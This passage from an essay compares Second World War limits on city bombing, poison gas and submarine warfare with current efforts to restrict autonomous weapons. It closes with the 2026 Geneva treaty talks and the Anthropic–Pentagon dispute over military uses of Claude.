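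The two air forces are his main example. Germany did not retaliate in kind for the British raids of May 1940. The Luftwaffe's plans ranked destroying enemy air power first, supporting the army and navy second, and strategic bombing last. Even its heavy bombers had to be able to dive-bomb, which made them worse at long-range attacks on cities. Britain, by contrast, attacked Berlin in response to twelve stray German bombers. The RAF had been building itself around strategic bombing since the First World War. Trenchard was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him, and the service had set up its own colleges to teach the doctrine.

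Legro contrasts the British reaction with what the Allies did after German bombers raided Bari, a port in southern Italy, in December 1943. The bombers hit an American supply ship, the *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany started using gas. Mustard spread through the harbour, where sailors were in the water, and clouds of it drifted over the town. Legro estimates that the raid killed about 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, and that many of them died from the contaminated air and water. Allied commanders imposed censorship and had doctors describe the injuries only in general terms. When they could no longer keep the secret, they prepared a statement repeating that the Allies would not use gas first.

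The cover-up suggests that the Allies wanted to avoid a gas war, but Bari is a poor comparison to the bombs on London because the gas was American. The Allies had no German violation to avenge and good reason to be embarrassed.

A better comparison is an incident in September 1939, when Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jaslo and killed several German soldiers. The German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack. The German Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, but General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, prevented this. In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and had twelve soldiers with mustard gas wounds. They concluded that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen and did not pursue the matter.

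Legro also compares his theory with three others, which attribute escalation to random accidents of war, to the fear of being struck first, or to a push for escalation by all military organisations. His cultural theory fits all seven of the episodes he examines, and none of the others fits more than three. However, Legro chose the episodes and worked out each rival theory's predictions himself, already knowing what had happened. The historian Williamson Murray disputes his description of the Luftwaffe, arguing that it did emphasise strategic bombing, and Legro grants that some of its officers did. The Luftwaffe bombed British cities for eight months from September 1940, whatever its officers believed.

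### The submarine comparison

The powers had also tried to limit submarine warfare. Under rules that Britain and Germany reaffirmed in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first getting everyone aboard to safety. These rules were binding law and much more exact than anything the powers had agreed about bombing, yet they were the first of the three limits to fail. A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* on 3 September 1939, killing 112 people, and by October Germany had largely abandoned the rules in attacks on British shipping.

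Scharre and Lamberth think submarines could hardly follow the rules. A submarine's main protection was being hard to see, and it had to surface to give a warning. Britain armed its merchant ships, and even an unarmed ship could radio the submarine's position to the navy. Submarines also had no room for a merchant crew. They suggest that a complete ban on submarines would have been clearer, but the problem they describe is more whether a captain could obey the rule and survive than whether he understood it.

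This does not explain the *Athenia*, because nothing was threatening the German submarine. Legro notes that the evening was clear, that the captain came close enough to see it was a passenger ship, and that headquarters had that day repeated the order to respect the rules. But Germany had trained its submariners to be aggressive and to attack trade. When the news reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of the navy did not believe a German submarine was responsible, but Karl Dönitz, who had trained the crews, thought one might well have been.

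The Royal Navy saw the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers and did not train its crews to attack merchant shipping. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* about 2,000 yards away. It surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

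Legro's explanation accounts better for who broke the rules first than for whether the rules lasted. Britain stopped following them against Germany in the spring of 1940. Legro also notes that the American navy neglected submarines between the wars, despite their potential value against Japan. Yet according to Scharre and Lamberth, the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The need to cut off an island enemy's supplies seems to have mattered more than the navy's twenty-year habit of neglecting submarines.

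In a 1997 article, *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro asked whether better-established norms had held up better, comparing the three limits by how specific, durable and widely accepted each was. He concluded that service culture predicted wartime restraint better than any of these qualities. The submarine rules were precise but failed, which is evidence against the view that precise wording protects a limit. They are weaker evidence against Scharre's point, which is about simplicity, because a rule can be precise without being simple.

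### What Churchill knew, and what he already wanted

Scharre and Lamberth's account of August 1940 depends on the British reacting to what they believed was a deliberate German decision to bomb London. The Past's *The Battle of Britain*, a popular history, likewise says that Churchill interpreted the bombing as a deliberate attack on civilians. Legro, however, suspects that Churchill knew the bombing was a mistake and was looking for an excuse.

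Legro's most dramatic evidence is also his weakest. He suggests that the British may have learned from intercepted German signals that Hitler had put London off limits. For this he cites a book by David Irving, who relied on an interview with R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer. Legro says in a footnote that nothing corroborates the interview, and adds only that such an intercept is "not unthinkable". Irving's figure for the dead at Dresden was far too high, so he is a poor source to rely on without corroboration.

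Legro's other evidence is circumstantial but better. If Germany had decided to start bombing London, it would presumably have sent more than twelve aircraft. Churchill had remarked earlier that any one German raid affected very few people. He had been considering an attack on Berlin since July, and he saw advantages in waiting for longer nights and the new Stirling bombers. He could have believed the raid was deliberate and still welcomed the excuse. If he already meant to bomb Berlin at the start of September, the stray bombs brought the attack forward by about a week.

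The political scientist George Quester suggests another motive, that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw the Luftwaffe away from the RAF's airfields. The bombing had roughly that effect, but Legro finds little direct evidence that Churchill intended it. The historian Frederick Sallagar points out that the RAF's fighter force was in much less trouble on 24 August than it would be two weeks later.

The evidence that Britain wanted a bombing campaign before August is much stronger than the evidence about what Churchill knew. RAF officers had been lobbying for one since the invasion of France. On 25 May the chiefs of staff concluded that economic pressure, bombing and revolts in the occupied countries might defeat Germany. Churchill had doubted for years that bombing civilians could win a war, and as late as 7 May he opposed unrestricted bombing because Germany had the stronger air force. By 8 July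 he was writing that only an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers" would bring Hitler down.

Legro attributes this change to the RAF, whose advice Churchill heard constantly once he became prime minister. But France had fallen in the meantime, and in the same passage Churchill said that without such an attack he did not see a way through. This sounds at least as much like desperation as air force doctrine. The best argument for Legro's view is that Britain had other uses for its bombers, including attacking the German invasion fleet and helping the navy at sea. The RAF's beliefs help explain why the government preferred to send them to Germany.

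The directive of February 1942, which made civilian morale the main target, followed months of planning, so an accident cannot explain it. Legro deliberately leaves such intentional decisions out of his 1994 article, but his broader theory fits this one well because the RAF had believed in attacking morale since Trenchard's time. Scharre's description of small steps also fits, because by 1942 British crews had been hitting houses around their targets for almost two years.

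The American fire raids on Japan are harder to explain with Legro's argument. The American air force had built its doctrine around precision bombing, but it still burned Tokyo after precision bombing failed to produce results.

### Was gas worth using?

Scharre and Lamberth give two explanations for the restraint on gas. When they discuss bombing, they emphasise the clear line. In their history of gas, they call the 1925 treaty a helpful focal point but say the key difference from the First World War was that everyone now knew gas would not change the outcome. Gas had killed an estimated 90,000 people in that war, less than 1 per cent of the dead. If the second explanation is right, governments gave up little by not using gas, and the clear line explains less of their restraint.

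Legro found that military planners saw military value in gas. In a 1939 review, the British expected chemical troops to play a larger part in the next war than in the last, and after tests that December, British officers called gas a weapon "of great value". In July 1944, British planners thought it might help the Allies break through if their advance stalled in Italy or France. The head of Germany's chemical forces believed that whoever struck first would have a considerable advantage.

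But the officers who would have had to use gas mostly didn't want it. British army officers remembered it as a nuisance that brought civilian chemists into their battles, and the RAF did not want to give up space in its bombers. The German army planned to win by moving fast, and gas would have clogged its supply lines and left it with casualties who needed intensive care. Legro calls these attitudes culture, but much of this reluctance could equally be a sensible judgment that gas did not suit the war these officers were fighting. His evidence often doesn't show which explanation is right.

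Legro does have one good test. In 1942 the British army wanted to ignore reports that Japan was using gas in China, because retaliation might bring gas attacks on India, which was poorly protected. By 1944 India was no longer in danger, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Legro takes this as a sign that they disliked gas whatever the circumstances. They may also have been thinking of Europe. They refused on 28 June 1944, three weeks after the Normandy landings, when a gas war would have endangered British troops in France.

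### Fear of retaliation, and desperation

Perhaps governments showed restraint only toward enemies who could retaliate. Germany bombed Poland, which could barely reply, and Japan used gas on China, which had no gas of its own. Germany also murdered people with gas in the Holocaust, but never used it on the battlefield against an enemy that could respond with gas. American bombers burned Japanese cities when Japan could not do the same to American ones. When Stalin feared a German gas attack in 1942, Churchill promised that Britain would retaliate with gas on the Soviet Union's behalf. His chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because they could not have checked a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas.

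Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why the ban on gas held when the limits on bombing failed. Britain and Germany could bomb each other's cities just as they could gas them, and both knew it in 1940. Nor does it easily explain American restraint against Japan, which by 1945 could have used gas against American troops but not against American cities. The United States considered gas for its planned invasion and never used it. Legro points out that the Allies found it acceptable to burn Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flame-throwers, while some thought it illegitimate to kill them there with gas. Neither retaliation nor military value easily accounts for that distinction, which looks much more like Schelling's clear line, supported by a long-standing horror of poison.

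Desperation helps to explain Britain's turn to bombing in 1940, but it did not lead Germany to use gas in 1945, when its government was about to be destroyed. German commanders gave their chemical stocks priority on an overloaded transport system so that no accident would give the Allies a pretext to use gas. One historian has suggested that Hitler did order gas attacks at the end and that his officers failed to carry them out, which would mean that the restraint by then came from the officers.

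All of these comparisons come from one war. RAND, the American research institute, acknowledged in its study of how the bombing escalated that relying on a single conflict introduces an unavoidable bias. The limit on gas was also never tested by a German invasion of Britain. If German troops had landed in 1940, the British planned to use gas against captured ports, where the dockworkers would have had no protection.

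## How well does the comparison fit autonomous weapons?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on such weapons. His 2018 book, *Army of None*, examines past efforts to restrict weapons, including attempts to limit city bombing, to judge whether governments could limit autonomous weapons. He concludes that restraint needs a clear limit, a weapon whose horror outweighs its military usefulness, and enough transparency for each government to see that the others are complying. He thinks governments hold back because they fear retaliation in kind, and that a treaty helps them agree on where to stop but doesn't restrain anyone by itself.

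### Scharre's options

Scharre sets out four options: a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, a ban on those that target people, non-binding "rules of the road", and a general principle about human judgment in war.

Scharre thought a full ban was unlikely to last. The Harpy, a drone that circles over a wide area looking for radars to attack, counts as fully autonomous, while the HARM, a missile that cannot search in this way, counts as semi-autonomous. Governments would have to draw the line between them. Autonomous weapons are useful when an enemy is jamming communications, and few people find an attack on a radar especially horrifying. Armed robots under human control would also need only "a flip of the switch", or a software patch, to become autonomous, and Scharre expected governments at war to make the change quickly.

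Scharre was more hopeful about banning weapons that target people. The navy engineer John Canning summed up the rule as "let machines target machines; let people target people". If a malfunctioning weapon attacks a tank, the soldier inside can climb out, but soldiers have no similar way to escape a weapon that targets people. Scharre also thought armies would give up little by accepting such a ban, because keeping a person in control of a sentry gun delays its fire by about half a second. But he wrote this before the full-scale war in Ukraine, where small drones routinely hunt individual soldiers and jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. Letting such a drone finish an attack alone now looks more militarily useful than it did then.

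The rules of the road would cover crises short of war, with provisions such as "robotic vehicles should not fire unless fired upon". Scharre expected them to collapse in wartime, as the submarine rules had. The general principle would require a person to know enough about each attack to judge whether it was lawful, and would restrict the weapon to operating within limits of time, place and type of target.

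In their 2022 report, Scharre and Lamberth group these conditions into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horror. Feasibility covers clarity and verification, as well as whether armed forces can comply in practice and how many countries have to agree. Compliance matters for the bombing case because they suggest that the limits on bombing might have been more successful if air defences had developed differently. They reject a general ban on military AI, which they compare to a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization", and look for specific uses to restrict.

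In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre still sees strong competitive pressure to remove humans in at least some situations. But he expects armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons slowly, with isolated use over the next five to ten years and wider use over fifteen to twenty. The one binding rule he would choose for nuclear forces is human control over any decision to use the weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping have already endorsed. He thinks the United States should follow it whatever other countries do, because automating a nuclear launch would be unwise. Transparency, which he called essential in 2018, matters less for a rule worth following unilaterally.

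### A human approves every target

Suppose that two countries, North and South, are at war, and each has promised that a human will approve every target its drones attack.

If South jams the radio link to North's drones, North's operators can no longer see what the drones see. The drones can turn back, which would make jamming an excellent defence, or they can carry on alone. British bomber crews had a similar problem in 1940, when German fighters drove them to fly at night and they often could not find their targets. In both cases, an attacker who obeys the rule may have to abandon the attack because of the enemy's defences. But a bomber's crew could decide they were lost and take their bombs home. North's engineers have to decide in advance what a drone will do without a link, and every drone with the same software will follow that decision.

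After losing many drones, North installs an update that lets them attack radars and missile launchers by themselves whenever the link fails. This resembles the British decision of 15 May 1940 to allow raids on oil plants and blast furnaces. Both were limited extensions with a plausible military reason, made while a battle was going badly. The Germans could see the British change that same night, when bombs fell on the Ruhr, but South might never learn about the update.

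Inspections would not help much. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a country could update its software as soon as the inspectors left, far more easily than it could build more missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Researchers have no comparable measurement that would reveal what an AI system will do.

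One night, one of North's drones mistakes the radar at a civilian airport for a military one and kills people in the terminal. The closest match is the stray bombing of London on 24 August 1940. Like Britain then, South has to guess whether the attack was deliberate. But South also can't tell whether a person approved it, because the wreckage would look the same either way. The neutral commission that Geoffrey Mander proposed in 1939 would have visited the scene. A modern version would also need North's software and communications logs, which North would have strong reason to keep secret.

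North may also have kept its promise, with an operator approving the wrong target. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, American forces used Maven, a software system that helps commanders find and choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that one American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose AI model Claude reportedly ran in the system, said in June that a human makes the final decision. If that is right, the strike would not have broken a rule requiring human approval. Unlike the promises of 1939, which limited what bombs could be aimed at, this rule governs how an armed force makes its decisions, and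 the force can follow it and still kill civilians.

South concludes that North has cheated and quietly takes its own operators out of the decision. In 1940 both sides replied in public, but with autonomous weapons the limit could end without either government being sure that it had. South might have dropped it on suspicion alone, before any drone hit an airport.

The two governments might also have less time to think. In 1940, two weeks passed between the stray bombs on London and the first great attack on the docks. Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but he knows of no good equivalent in war.

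### Where the cases are alike and where they differ

The strongest similarity is that autonomy, like the bombing of cities, is a matter of degree. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is. They trace the technology back through the Norden bombsight, a combination of optics, a computer and an autopilot that American bombers used in the Second World War. Since the 1980s the United States has had Patriot missile batteries and shipboard guns that can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than a person could.

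Armed forces already own autonomous systems for uses that few people object to, just as they owned bombers in 1939. Governments could leave poison gas in storage, but no navy is likely to switch off its missile defences. Any further expansion of their targets would happen in small steps, perhaps from incoming missiles to the launchers that fired them, and then to the launchers' crews.

The comparison is weaker on accuracy. Better aim would have removed one of the main arguments for bombing cities. Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons might make war more precise when they work properly, and a ban could then lead to more civilian deaths. He also warns that AI systems often fail badly in conditions unlike those they were trained for, and that armed forces should expect worse results in war than in testing. The Norden bombsight supports his warning, since its American users expected far more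 precision than they got over Europe.

The number of countries involved also matters. Scharre and Lamberth found that complicated arms agreements had worked between the United States and the Soviet Union partly because only two parties had to agree. Restraint in 1940 also depended mainly on two governments, each with a large and expensive air force. Drones, however, are cheap, and software costs almost nothing to copy. Scharre thinks autonomy will eventually help weaker forces most, because building a weapon that finds its own targets is easier than protecting a long-distance radio link from jamming.

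### A ban, or rules on use?

Scharre's lesson from 1940 is that governments should find the simplest rule they can. Some rules could avoid the question of whether a human or a machine decided to attack. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. This ban would be easy to understand and much easier to check than a rule about software, but few armies seem likely to accept it now that small armed drones have been used so widely in Ukraine.

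If Legro is right that the armed services' beliefs decide whether an accident leads to escalation, then what officers learn and what wins them promotion may matter more than the wording of a treaty. Scharre illustrates how deep such beliefs go with US drone crews. The Air Force, where being a pilot carries prestige, has its crews wear flight suits in ground stations built like cockpits. The Army calls its crews "operators" and was quicker to automate take-off and landing. Scharre also says that senior American officers strongly believe humans should stay "in the loop", although official policy does not require it. Legro would presumably find this belief reassuring, at least until a service built its plans around autonomous drones as the RAF had built its own around the bomber. The belief also wouldn't restrain an enemy whose officers didn't share it.

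Those who emphasise retaliation would want each side to keep a credible threat of reply, as the powers did with gas. The threat works only if a government can detect a violation and its reply would hurt the violator. A reply in kind may add little, because being attacked by autonomous drones may not be much worse than being attacked by the same drones flown by pilots. This advice also conflicts with a ban on developing the weapons, since a government could not threaten to use something it had promised not to build. If it did build them, it would create the ready-made plans and equipment that, on Legro's account, make escalation more likely.

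The historical record gives supporters of a full ban a good argument. Scharre finds that rules allowing a weapon in some places but not others, including those on aircraft, submarines and incendiaries, have almost always failed in war. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has therefore opposed any compromise that would allow autonomous weapons only away from civilians, such as under the sea. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told Scharre that a ban could also create a stigma that affects countries that haven't joined it. Scharre doubted that a campaign without the major powers could succeed, but a 2018 Defense.info review of his book *Army of None* points out that campaigners won the land mine treaty by appealing directly to the public.

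Those who would regulate the use of autonomous weapons rather than ban them point to weapons already in service. A ban would have to exempt ships' missile defences or lose the support of every major navy, and each exemption would make the line less clear. They also say that a ban would disarm only the countries that obey the law. Horowitz and Kahn want a framework based on the degree of autonomy, which describes the technology better than a yes-or-no definition does. But in wartime commanders would have to judge how much autonomy was too much, and commanders in 1940 had to make similar judgments about how close to houses they could bomb. The bombing case suggests that relying on such judgments is a serious weakness. A ban on machines that choose people as targets would avoid some of this weakness, but armies would still have to define what counts as choosing and could hardly check each other's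 software.

### The position in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At the review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty. By the middle of that week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported the idea, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

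After an all-night session, the conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, attributes the lack of a binding commitment to Russian objections. Activists quoted by ABC News blamed the United States as well.

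A Russian diplomat told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States wants freedom to develop the weapons, and the White House has called on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI. Both countries opposed a general resolution on military AI that a UN committee passed by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

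China's position is less clear. In April 2018 it became the first permanent member of the Security Council to support some kind of ban. But CIGI reports that in early 2026 China, like the United States, Russia and Israel, refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Each government wants limits but fears that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit them.

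Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes how both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and some attacks. Scharre says that people still control most of the drones remotely, with roughly one operator for each. ABC News reports activists' claims that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but not in large numbers. Adoption has so far been slower than Scharre predicted in 2018. Slow adoption is weak evidence of restraint, though, because Russia and Ukraine had no agreed limit to keep and the technology may not have been good enough.

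In the United States, a supplier has also sought limits. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Horowitz and Kahn write that the dispute was partly about definitions, because "fully autonomous weapons", the term used by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant something different from the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems". They also think it is unclear what a large language model like Claude would currently add to such a weapon.

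*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In August 2026 a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Aircraft makers in 1940 had no comparable means of limiting how an air force used their bombers.
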